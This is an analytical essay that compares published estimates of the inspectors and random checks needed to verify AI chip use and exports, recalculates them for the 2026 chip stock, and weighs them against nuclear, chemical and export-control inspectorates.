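Three papers from 2023 estimate how much inspection AI chips would need. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could monitor every AI chip in the world for forbidden training runs. CNAS planned a staff of 33 to check controlled chips sold abroad. Baker calculated the number of checks but not the number of inspectors. For a fleet of 10 million chips, Shavit's method requires about 50 times as many checks as CNAS's, although the sampling formulas are almost the same. Nearly all of that gap comes from differences in the size and length of the violation each method is designed to catch.

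### Checks needed to catch a training run

Shavit's inspectors would look for traces of a forbidden training run rather than missing chips. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's firmware would save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and record the snapshot's cryptographic fingerprint. The owner would have to provide a record of the training run that produced the snapshot. One chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run would be enough to expose the violation.

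The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Shavit's formula for the number of chips to check in each window is

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × W))) × W/T

H is the number of operations in the smallest run that inspectors must catch, a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. C is the number of chips in the fleet, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and W is the length of the window in days.

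This is mostly the logarithm formula with different letters. The number of chips needed for a run of H operations, H/(a × T), is the violation size, M, and C is the fleet size, N. The snapshot term, 1 − e^(−f × W), is the chance that a chip used for a whole window has saved at least one snapshot, so it acts as the sensitivity, q. It is 95% with one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day window. The last factor, W/T, lowers the number of checks needed per window when a run lasts several windows, because inspectors get several chances to catch it.

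The 232 inspectors come from a footnote about a future world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. Shavit took this size from a projected larger version of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The run takes about 38,200 chip-days, or 1,273 chips for 30 days.
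2. About 95% of those chips, or 1,210, would have saved a snapshot. That is one chip in 8,266.
3. For a 90% chance of finding one, inspectors must check about 19,000 chips in each 30-day window, or 232,000 a year.
4. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors are enough.

Shavit notes that this is slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. His results for a fleet of 10 million ordinary H100s show that the comparison depends heavily on the size of the run.

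| Training run | Operations | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.3 × 10^26 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T (projected) | 1.3 × 10^28 | 58 |

The footnote's figure is three times the one for Chinchilla-280B because the footnote's chips are three times as fast, so a violator needs only a third as many.

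Anyone repeating the calculation should use the formula in Shavit's main text, because the appendix that derives it contains two errors. It reverses the final inequality, which would make the required sample size a maximum instead of a minimum, and it misplaces an exponent. The caption of his results table gives a run length of 30 days, but the figures for small fleets fit a run of one year. Run length makes almost no difference for large fleets, because a run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips but gives inspectors twice as long to find one of them.

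Several of Shavit's assumptions affect the staffing figure. A snapshot from the first 10^25 operations doesn't prove that a run exceeded the threshold, because the owner could have stopped the run at that point. The 90% chance of detection therefore applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold. To have the same chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations, inspectors would have to set the threshold, H, at half that amount, which doubles the checks to about 463,000 and the staff to 463.

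Snapshots also have to be frequent enough. If chips saved one every 100 days instead of every ten, only 26% of the chips in a 30-day run would hold any evidence, and inspectors would need 849,000 checks a year instead of 232,000. Saving one every day would reduce the number only to 220,000, so there is little reason to slow the chips down with more frequent logging.

Some chips would keep no logs. Shavit accepts that many older chips lack the necessary security features, and that owners would need exemptions for work such as climate modelling until firmware can reliably distinguish it from AI training. Inspectors could confirm that an exempt chip was in its rack, but not what it had computed. The estimate of 232 inspectors also excludes the people who would compare the fingerprints with the owners' training records and rerun parts of the training on a neutral computer.

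### Training for longer, or on more chips

An owner might try to avoid detection by training on fewer chips for longer. Shavit's appendix shows that this barely helps. If the run originally used a share b of the fleet, and the owner makes it k times longer with 1/k of the chips, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − b/k)^(k × s)

In the reference fleet, inspectors who make 230 checks during a six-month run on 10,000 chips have a 90.1% chance of detecting it. If the owner used 1,000 chips for five years instead, inspectors would make 2,300 checks during the run, and the chance would be 90.0%. For a run on 20% of the fleet, the largest share Shavit considers, using one-hundredth as many chips for 100 times as long would reduce the chance of detection only from 90% to about 87%.

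However, inspectors would take longer to find the slow run, with only a 21% chance of catching it in the first six months. The delay matters less if the model is useless until training ends, but a partly trained model may already be worth having.

If the owner uses more chips for less time, more chips end up holding evidence of the run. Suppose the 30-day run on 1,273 chips became a three-day run on 12,730. Each chip would have only a 26% chance of saving a snapshot, but about 3,300 chips would hold evidence instead of 1,210. Shavit proves that spreading a run over more chips never lowers the chance of detection.

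The proof depends on the fingerprints staying on the chips after the run. A chip that was only missing leaves no such trace once its owner puts it back. Logs would therefore be most useful for catching short violations, if owners could not erase them unnoticed.

### Why CNAS needs 33 people for 500 checks

CNAS used the same inputs as the reference fleet, because it estimated that 1 million controlled chips had been exported by 2023. It rounded the resulting 460 checks a year up to 500.

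One person could do that work, but the plan has 33 posts, one in each of 30 offices and three at headquarters. The table extends the comparison to the plan's full capacity of 1,000 checks per office. The first two cost figures come from CNAS, and the third is calculated by applying CNAS's prices to the full capacity.

| Exported chips | Checks per year | Office staff needed for the checks | Total staff in the plan | Annual cost |
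|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500 | 0.5 | 33 | $10.9 million |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 5 | 33 | $11.8 million |
| 65 million | 30,000 | 30 | 33 | $16.8 million |

CNAS estimated $300,000 per post by roughly doubling the average BIS salary to cover offices and other overheads. At 500 checks a year, these posts make up nine-tenths of the cost. CNAS checked its budget against another BIS programme, which had 114 new posts and cost $37.6 million a year. At the same cost per post, 33 people would again cost $10.9 million. This comparison supports CNAS's estimate of the cost per post, but not its estimate of how many posts are needed.

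With five regional offices instead of 30, eight people could handle 5,000 checks a year, and their posts would cost $2.4 million. But many owners would have to send their chips abroad, and the extra delivery time would undermine the short deadline the scheme depends on. The extra offices are therefore useful even if their staff have little to do.

Inspectors could use that spare capacity to detect much smaller violations. CNAS writes that ideally only tens or hundreds of chips would reach China each year, but it sets the violation size at 10,000. At full capacity, all 30 offices together could make 15,000 checks per window, enough for a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 154 chips out of a million. This would require the same 33 people and cost about $6 million more a year.

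CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips while such purchases remain a small part of the market, but this would weaken the plan. A smuggler could collect 10,000 chips through 1,250 purchases of eight chips each, and inspectors would never select any of those chips for inspection.

CNAS suggests a first trial that would set up the registry and assign some of BIS's existing inspectors to chip checks. It thinks the trial could cost less than $1 million.

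### Why the number of checks differs so much

Baker assumes a fleet of 2.5 billion chips, much larger than the other two. He chose a number far above actual production to test whether inspections would still be affordable. At $1,000 each, the chips would cost $2.5 trillion, roughly what the world spends on research and development in a year. For a 90% chance of detecting a violation that uses 100,000 chips for a year, inspectors would need 58,000 checks a year, or 580,000 if the violation uses only 10,000 chips.

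Baker compares this with the work of nuclear inspectors, who by his rough estimate examine about 165,000 items and seals a year. Chip inspectors would have between a third as many items to examine and three and a half times as many. Baker does not estimate how many inspectors the chip checks would require, but at Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks per inspector, they would take 58 to 580 people.

The next table applies all three methods to a fleet of 10 million chips, with a 90% chance of detection. A chip-day is one chip running, or missing, for one day.

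| Method | Smallest violation | Size in chip-days | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | 1,273 chips for 30 days | 38,200 | 232,000 |
| CNAS | 10,000 chips for six months | 1.8 million | 4,600 |
| Baker, smaller violation | 10,000 chips for a year | 3.7 million | 2,300 |
| Baker, larger violation | 100,000 chips for a year | 37 million | 230 |

Shavit's plan requires roughly 50 times as many checks a year as the CNAS plan. Inspectors need about eight times as many checks per window because only 1,210 chips would hold evidence of the training run, compared with 10,000 missing chips in the CNAS plan. There are also about six times as many windows a year because each lasts 30 days instead of six months.

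When the violation lasts for the whole window and involves a small share of the fleet, a single formula reproduces all these results:

checks per year ≈ 840 × fleet ÷ (violation in chip-days × sensitivity)

The figure of 840 comes from multiplying 365 days by 2.3, the multiplier for a 90% chance of detection. Shavit uses a sensitivity of 95%, while the other two papers effectively use 100%. Baker notes that his formula and Shavit's are nearly equivalent for the values he uses.

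Shavit chose a short window so that inspectors would find a violation within a month. The fingerprints stay on the chips, so inspectors could spread the same 19,000 checks over six months and still have a 90% chance of finding a 30-day run within six months of its end. They would need about 38,000 checks a year instead of 232,000, and 38 inspectors instead of 232. The other 194 inspectors might be worth paying for if governments could still stop the developer from using the model, but not if they could only impose a penalty.

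Shavit and CNAS also count different chips. Shavit counts every AI chip in the world, because a government could make several companies contribute to a secret training run. Inspectors who audited only one of those companies could miss the run if it used a tiny share of that company's chips. Checking every company's chips at the same rate avoids this problem without extra checks, but it requires access to all of them. CNAS counts only chips that have left the United States under export controls, so inspectors could have far fewer chips to check even with the same target.

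### Can one inspector check 1,000 chips a year?

Both staffing estimates rely on a rate of 1000 chips per person per year. Shavit writes that an inspector "might be expected to verify at least 1000 chips a year", especially if owners bring the chips to a central place. CNAS gives the same number as the maximum for one person in an office. Neither supports it with a time study.

An inspector who works 220 eight-hour days a year has 1,760 hours, so 1,000 checks would allow about an hour and three-quarters each. If a chip that arrives by post takes an hour to check, including paperwork, that is plenty of time, and one person could check 1,760 a year. If two inspectors spent two hours together on each server at a regional centre, they would average 440 chips each per year. At that rate, Shavit's 232,000 checks would take about 530 people.

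An average of 1,000 chips a year per inspector is much harder to reach with site visits. If two inspectors spend four days on each visit and ten minutes on each chip, they need to check about 40 chips per visit to reach that rate. In the reference fleet, they check fewer than two per visit, or 46 a year per inspector.

The table applies the same visit times to Shavit's 10 million chips and 30-day windows.

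| Sites | Checks per visit | Inspectors | Checks per inspector per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 50,000 chips | 95 | 110 | 2,100 |
| 2,000 of 5,000 chips | 10 | 907 | 255 |
| 20,000 of 500 chips | 1.6 | 5,450 | 42 |

Shavit's estimate of 232 is therefore too high if almost all chips are in very large data centres, and far too low if many are in small ones. The problem is even clearer for smaller fleets. For the reference fleet, with H100s and the same training run, his formula gives about 7,700 checks a year. Eight inspectors could do these at 1,000 checks each, but it would take about 86 if they had to travel to the 200 sites.

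Bringing chips to a central place spares inspectors the travel but creates work for owners. If owners sent away an eight-chip server for a week for each of 232,000 checks, the fleet would lose about 0.36% of its annual capacity, equivalent to 36,000 chips standing idle all year. That could be harder to negotiate than paying a few hundred more inspectors.

### Recalculating for the chips of late 2026

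Any update has to distinguish the number of chips from their computing power, because most published totals are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. For example, a table in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists an estimated 147,645 A100s sold in early 2022, which count as only 46,554 H100-equivalents, but a registry used to select chips for inspection would still have 147,645 entries.

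News reports sometimes confuse the number of chips with the equivalent number of H100s. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* first gives a figure from Stanford University's AI Index as 17.1 million "GPUs", meaning chips, and later as the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s.

The best available figure for the number of AI chips comes from a July 2026 *New York Times* article, quoted in Chip Briefing's newsletter, *Weekly*. The *Times* reported that data centres held about 20 million chips, according to Epoch AI, and that the number would double roughly every nine months. At that rate, there would be about 28 million by early December.

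Nvidia's figures support at least part of this total. Its chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell chips from Nvidia's revenue and prices. The remainder of the global total includes older Nvidia chips, those made for China, and chips from companies such as Google and Amazon.

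Computing power is growing faster than the number of chips. Stanford estimated that the total was 17.1 million H100-equivalents in early 2026 and growing 3.3 times a year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Epoch AI found growth of 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At these rates, 17.1 million would grow to between 41 and 51 million H100-equivalents by early December, or roughly 45 million.

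Shavit's estimate depends on the fleet's total computing power, because his formula multiplies the number of chips by their speed. His future fleet of 10 million fast chips has the computing power of 30 million H100s, a level the world probably passed in mid-2026. For 45 million H100-equivalents, a threshold of 10^25 operations would require about 344,000 checks a year, or 344 inspectors at his rate of 1,000 checks per inspector per year.

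That threshold is now very low compared with what the largest data centres can do. At full speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10^25 operations in about two hours. The next table uses higher thresholds but keeps the 30-day runs and windows.

| Threshold (operations) | Time at Colossus 2, at full speed | Checks per year | Inspectors at 1,000 checks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2 hours | 344,000 | 344 |
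| 10^26 | 19 hours | 34,400 | 34 |
| 10^27 | 8 days | 3,430 | 3 |
| 10^28 | 78 days | 330 | 0.3 |

Real training runs are slower than this, but the table shows that moving the threshold by one row changes the number of checks tenfold, whereas error in Epoch AI's estimates might raise or lower it by half. Epoch AI says most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two, and it doesn't subtract retired chips.

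The last column is again realistic only if inspectors don't travel. At a threshold of 10^27, they would draw about 282 chips per window. If each chip were at a different site, visiting them all would take about 125 inspectors, not three.

Shavit expects the most worrying runs to stay near the frontier, where a few checks are enough. This is plausible for capabilities no one has seen before. But he notes that better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. A government trying to keep a particular capability out of reach would therefore have to lower its threshold over time, and each halving would double the number of checks needed, even if the fleet stopped growing.

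CNAS's plan covers only exported chips, which are part of the world's stock of 28 million. Even if inspectors had to cover the whole stock, they would need about 12,900 checks a year, less than half of the plan's capacity, so the staff would remain at 33. With Baker's violation sizes, they would need only 640 to 6,450 checks for the same stock. This is about a ninetieth of his original figures, because he assumed 2.5 billion chips, far more than exist today.

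CNAS set its violation size at 10,000 chips in 2023, and today's chips are faster. If the average chip is as powerful as 1.6 H100s, about 6,250 chips would now provide the same computing power. Covering the world's stock would take about 20,600 checks a year, which the 30 offices could still handle.

Thirty people would not be enough if the concern were running AI agents instead of training models. Epoch AI's separate index for this work counts memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. On that index, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, does the work of eight H200s. A smuggler would therefore need 1,250 GB300s to match 10,000 H200s, and inspectors sampling the whole stock evenly would need about 103,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per person, the offices would need 103 people.

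The factor of eight is Epoch AI's modelled prediction and has not been measured across many uses. When Epoch AI compared its prediction with the performance of one AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 handled only about half the predicted work. If the GB300's advantage over the H200 were four, the number of checks needed would fall to about 51,600, still well above the plan's capacity. By the same index, the world's capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year. To keep catching the diversion of a fixed amount of that capacity, inspectors would have needed 4.6 times as many checks by the end of the year.

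## What do existing inspectorates achieve with their staff?

If inspectors worked at the IAEA's rate, the reference fleet would need about 25 of them, while the staffing formula gives 10. Each IAEA inspector spends far fewer days a year on visits than the formula assumes, though the visits take no longer than assumed. Other inspectorates make many more or many fewer visits per person, mainly because their visits involve different work.

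### How much inspection a nuclear agreement allows

Most states accept IAEA inspections under agreements based on a model text from the early 1970s, known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 80 limits how many days a year inspectors may spend on routine inspections. The limits depend on "effective kilograms", a unit that counts material more heavily the closer it is to being usable in a weapon. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For enriched uranium, the IAEA multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram enriched to 4% counts as 0.0016 effective kilograms.

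In the table, E is the number of effective kilograms in the facility's stock or its yearly throughput, whichever is greater.

| Facility | Maximum routine inspection per year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 inspector-days |
| Other facility with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E inspector-days, or 450 if that is higher |
| Any other facility | 100 + 0.4 × E inspector-days |

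These limits apply to facilities with more than five effective kilograms. Those with less get at most one routine inspection a year. A day counts towards the limit only if the inspector has access to the facility, so travel and report-writing don't count.

The fuel plant in the IAEA's sampling example has 12,000 containers of 20 kg each, or 240,000 kg of uranium. Suppose the uranium is enriched to 4% and the plant handles no more than this amount in a year. Then E is 240,000 × 0.04², or 384, and the limit is 100 + 0.4 × 384 ≈ 254 inspector-days. To have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 75 containers, inspectors need to check a sample of 470. If they drew one such sample a year, they would have about half a day for each container.

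If the plant doubled its stock, the limit on inspection would rise by 60%, to 407 days, but the sample would double to 940 containers. The gap is wider for plutonium, because the limit grows with the square root of the stock. Inspectors may spend 949 days a year at a plant with 1,000 kg of plutonium and only twice as long, 1,897 days, at one with 4,000 kg, although a random sample would need four times as many checks to detect the same loss.

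States negotiating an agreement on AI chips might want a similar formula, because they would know in advance how much inspection they are accepting. But a square-root rule would weaken detection as the fleet grew. Suppose an agreement allowed 230 checks per window for a million chips and raised the limit in proportion to the square root of the fleet's size. At 10 million chips, inspectors could make 727 checks, and their chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips would fall from 90% to 52%.

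A fixed allowance per site, like the one for reactors, would suit data centres better. Under the plan for the reference fleet, two inspectors spend one day on site in each of 274 visits, an average of 2.7 inspector-days per site per year. An allowance of 50 inspector-days would leave plenty of time for longer searches or a second visit.

### What the IAEA aims to detect

INFCIRC/153 gives the purpose of safeguards as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but it defines neither term. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of technical experts spent several years turning this goal into numbers. The group settled on four parameters, which correspond to those in the chip calculations: a significant quantity (the violation size), a detection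 time (the window), a detection probability and a false-alarm probability.

A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The detection time depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA (2026) notes in a report on Iran that the goal is to detect a diversion of unused highly enriched uranium within one month. The goal is three months for spent reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

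The advisory group suggested a detection probability of 90% to 95%, with false alarms below 5%. The IAEA has generally planned individual inspections using detection probabilities of 90%, 50% or 20%. The lower levels apply to less sensitive material, so the 90% in the chip calculations matches the IAEA's standard for the most sensitive material.

The six-month window is less strict. If chip inspectors followed the IAEA's reasoning, they would base the window on how long a violator needs to train a forbidden model. For a two-month run like PaLM's, that suggests a window of 30 to 60 days, and the staffing formula gives 60 inspectors for a 30-day window. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to make frequent visits more manageable. Seals would shorten the monthly visits to a data centre, but inspectors would still have to travel there.

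### How many visits an IAEA inspector makes

The IAEA says its safeguards department has about 870 staff, including about 275 inspectors who regularly travel to facilities. According to its annual report, the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 verification activities in the field in 2024, at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations. That is about 11 activities per inspector.

The total for 2025 was slightly lower, at nearly 3,000, according to an IAEA video described in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). One likely reason is that the IAEA stopped its work in Iran when Israel attacked nuclear facilities there in June 2025, and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors.

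The number of inspectors is less certain than the number of activities. The headline figure in heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* is higher, perhaps because it includes people who inspect only occasionally. The next table applies each rate to the reference fleet's 274 visits a year.

| Year and number of inspectors | Activities | Activities per inspector | Inspectors for 274 visits |
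|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, with 275 inspectors | 3,150 | 11.5 | 24 |
| 2025, with 275 inspectors | 3,000 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 2024, with 350 inspectors | 3,150 | 9.0 | 30 |

All three results are more than twice the formula's figure of 10 inspectors, which implies 27 visits per inspector. The IAEA's record of field days helps explain the difference. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to the head of its safeguards department, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA reported almost the same number for 2018. If it counts each inspector's days separately, which seems likely, 14,000 days for about 3,000 activities is 4.7 days per activity.

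The formula allows six field days per visit, three for each inspector, which slightly overestimates the length of a visit. But it greatly overestimates how much inspectors travel. It assumes each spends 165 days a year away from the office, whereas 14,000 days shared among 275 inspectors is only 51 each.

Inspectors presumably spend much of the remaining time training, preparing visits, maintaining equipment and assessing what they found. The formula allows one day per visit for all these tasks. If chip inspectors also spent 51 days a year in the field, the reference fleet would need about 32 inspectors for six-day visits, or 25 for visits of 4.7 days, the IAEA's average.

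### Why the comparison is imperfect

The IAEA's count of "activities" includes inspections, checks of a facility's design, and "complementary accesses", which are visits at 24 hours' notice or less to places that ordinary inspections might not cover. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 183 complementary accesses among that year's 3,011 activities. Inspectors may also carry out several activities on one trip, so 11 activities could take fewer than 11 trips.

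Inspection time also varies widely between facilities. A full inventory at a large nuclear plant can take up to 140 inspector-days, while a location with a few kilograms of uranium takes very little time. The time would vary less between data centres, because each would have only one or two chips in the sample, whatever its size.

The IAEA has advantages that a new inspectorate would lack. Its regional safeguards offices in Tokyo and Toronto shorten some trips. In 2025 it had nearly 1,400 cameras monitoring facilities while inspectors were elsewhere, and it acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Without these, it would probably need more inspectors. But chip inspectors might need less time in the office, because matching a serial number to a registry is simpler than accounting for tonnes of uranium in different chemical forms.

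The IAEA's record does support one part of the formula, that the number of sites matters more than the amount of material. Between 2010 and 2018, the quantity of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 24%, and the IAEA says its budget did not keep pace. From 2018 to 2024, the number of facilities and other locations rose by 5%, from 1,314 to about 1,380, and the number of activities also rose by 5%. This pattern fits an inspectorate whose main task is getting people to sites, though a comparison of two years is weak evidence of a trend.

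The IAEA's record gives less support to the 1,000 chips a year that Shavit and CNAS expect each inspector to check. Baker's rough estimate of 165,000 items and seals verified a year works out at 600 for each of 275 inspectors. More recent figures cover seals alone, with about 27,900 verified in 2021 and more than 24,000 in 2025, or roughly 90 to 100 per inspector. At 600 chips per inspector, Shavit's estimate would rise from 232 inspectors to about 390. The number needed for the reference fleet would not change, because each inspector there checks fewer than 50 chips a year.

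The IAEA also needs many people who are not inspectors. The department has about 870 staff, of whom 275 are inspectors, so there are roughly two other staff for each inspector. At the same ratio, a department with 25 chip inspectors would have about 80 staff. A chip inspectorate might manage with fewer, but probably not with the three headquarters staff in the CNAS plan.

For 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and reached its strongest conclusion, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 75 of them. For another 61 that had accepted the stricter Additional Protocol, it could reach that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had anything undeclared. More inspectors at declared sites would not necessarily have resolved those cases.

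### Chemical plants and nuclear missiles

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 100 inspectors. Before the pandemic it usually carried out 241 inspections of chemical plants a year, or about 2.4 per inspector. At that rate, the reference fleet would need 114 inspectors. But the rate greatly understates how much work each inspector did, because they were also overseeing the destruction of chemical weapons stockpiles, which continued until 2023.

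The convention's quotas are more useful for comparison than its staffing. For the less dangerous types of chemical plant, a state can receive at most three inspections a year plus 5% of the number of sites it has declared, up to a limit of 20. If one state had all 200 sites in the reference fleet, the same rule would allow 13 visits a year. Seven visits in six months would give inspectors about a 7% chance of catching a violator who had filled two sites with bad chips.

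If the sites were divided equally among ten states, the rule would allow 40 visits, four in each state, and the chance would rise to 19%. Extra inspectors could not raise it further. A quota like this can be reasonable for chemical plants that would need substantial changes before they could make weapons, but a data centre can run a forbidden program without any visible change to the building.

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, had an even smaller quota. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Each team could have up to ten inspectors, drawn from a list of up to 300 approved people per side. The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

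With 18 visits a year, nine in each window, inspectors of the reference fleet would have a 9% chance of catching two full sites. That quota worked for missiles because inspections were only one part of the system. The two countries also exchanged lists of their weapons and watched each other's bases by satellite, and a missile silo is much easier to see from space than a server. Baker reports that the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements, including New START's, have had no known major failures. That record is good, but it includes at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and it can't include attempts that went unnoticed.

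### Who inspects, and who would take the job

The number of people rival states need for inspections depends partly on whether they inspect each other or create an organisation to do it. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines this choice using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The database contains 99 compliance mechanisms, such as inspections or bans on concealment, from 33 arms-control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026.

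Inspectors may be sent by the treaty's parties, employed by an organisation that the treaty creates, or borrowed from an existing organisation. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, an organisation provides the inspectors in 47.4% of cases, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties.

These percentages probably come from small counts. They are consistent with 18 of 38 mechanisms in multilateral treaties and 3 of 61 in bilateral ones. Several mechanisms can come from the same treaty, so they are not independent examples. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use an organisation's inspectors.

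The practical argument for an organisation is stronger than the statistical one. If ten states each sent their own pairs of inspectors on the reference fleet's 274 visits, they would need ten times as many inspectors in total, and every data centre would have to admit ten sets of visitors. A shared inspectorate would need only one set of visits, and an accused state would find it harder to dismiss the findings as politically motivated. An agreement between only the United States and China could work without such an organisation.

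Organisations also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a future AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of things like electricity use and chip exports, with visits to investigate anomalies and routine visits to the most important sites. This would reduce travel but lose some of the assurance that random visits provide. An altered chip may draw the same power as a compliant one, in which case no anomaly would trigger a visit.

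Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a stronger point about pay. They put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors often have few private employers to choose from, but the paper expects AI companies to compete with an AI inspectorate for the same people. It adds that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits inspectors to seven years in the job.

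For hardware checks, the pay gap may matter less than these figures suggest. Someone who opens servers and reads serial numbers needs the skills of a data-centre technician, not a leading AI researcher. Suppose an inspectorate of 25 needed five people who could interpret firmware reports and training records. Paying those five $500,000 each and the other 20 $130,000 would cost $5.1 million a year, compared with $3.3 million if everyone earned $130,000. Governments could afford the difference, though they might struggle to fit $500,000 salaries into public-sector pay scales.

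High turnover would also increase the number of staff needed. If recruits stayed for seven years and spent the first six months in training, the inspectorate would have to employ about 27 people to keep 25 in the field. If they left for industry after two years, it would need about 33. More former inspectors would then work for the companies it inspects, and they would know how it plans its visits.

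### How the United States checks exported chips

The existing practice closest to chip inspection is the "end-use check", in which American officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether it is genuine and is using the goods as promised. BIS made about 1,000 of these checks in 2021, according to CNAS. About a tenth took place before BIS approved an export licence, and the rest after the goods had shipped.

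BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad in recent years. If they did all the checks, each would do more than 80, but other officials carry out some, so the true rate is lower. The next table compares BIS with the other inspectorates. The staff numbers for the OPCW and BIS are approximate, and the OPCW row covers only chemical plants.

| Inspectorate | Inspectors or officers | Visits a year | Visits per person | Staff for 274 visits |
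|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing formula | 10 | 274 | 27 | 10 |
| IAEA, 2024 | 275 | 3,150 | 11 | 24 |
| OPCW, before 2020 | 100 | 241 | 2.4 | 114 |
| BIS, 2021 | 12 | 1,000 | 83 | 3 |

The rates differ so widely because some visits involve much more work than others. An end-use check may need only one official, who lives in the region and spends a few hours at a company's office or warehouse. If a chip inspection only required checking that a few serial numbers were in the right racks, BIS's rate would be a reasonable guide. If inspectors also had to examine hardware, protect the owner's secrets and produce evidence that a rival government would accept, the IAEA's rate would be more realistic.

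End-use checks cover every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and officials can choose to visit buyers who look suspicious instead of sampling at random. This may catch more smugglers per visit, but it does not provide a known chance of detecting a violation by a company that looks respectable.

BIS has little spare capacity for AI chips. Its total budget was roughly $200 million in 2023. CNAS found that the core budget for administering and enforcing export controls had grown by about 2.5% since 2020 after inflation, although the bureau's responsibilities had expanded considerably. CNAS asked Congress to give BIS another $57 million a year, of which $10–12 million would pay for the chip registry and inspections and about $45 million for modernising the rest of its enforcement.

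CNAS also suggests encouraging nine countries and territories, including Malaysia, Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates, to set up their own checks on buyers, with BIS helping to train the officials. This would cost the United States less, and local inspectors would have shorter journeys and fewer problems with language and legal access. But their governments also want data-centre investment, so they might be reluctant to find violations that could drive it away.

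### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, uses Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to rent computing power to Chinese companies. American authorities suspect it of diverting advanced chips to China. A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, described in The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, gives the first official timeline of the checks in the case.

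The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Commerce agents and Singapore police then made on-site checks and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, before the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. The statement gives no information on whether any chips were missing, so the case is not yet evidence of how well on-site checks detect diversion.

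The Megaspeed case shows how slowly on-site checks can follow suspicion. At least four months passed between the opening of the investigation and the request for Nvidia's records, and the checks came later still. If Megaspeed's chips had been part of the reference fleet, inspectors would have had most of a six-month window, and perhaps more than one window, to draw a random sample from them. An owner could have used the same time to move hardware or prepare documents.

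Such cases are even harder to investigate when the hardware crosses borders. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia is investigating whether chips were re-exported. A check at a company's office in Singapore cannot confirm that its servers are in a Malaysian data centre, so officials have to follow the hardware from country to country, with each government's permission.

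The penalties may also depend on diplomacy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, the case illustrates why a high chance of detection may not deter a violator whose punishment is uncertain. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a similar problem in arms control, where states rarely demand a special inspection of a country with a powerful protector. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so no government has to make an accusation.

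### New rules, same inspectors

Even a perfect check of Megaspeed's hardware could have missed part of what worried US officials. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and use them remotely while every chip sits unaltered in its declared rack. Older export controls applied to the physical chips, so they largely didn't cover this kind of remote use.

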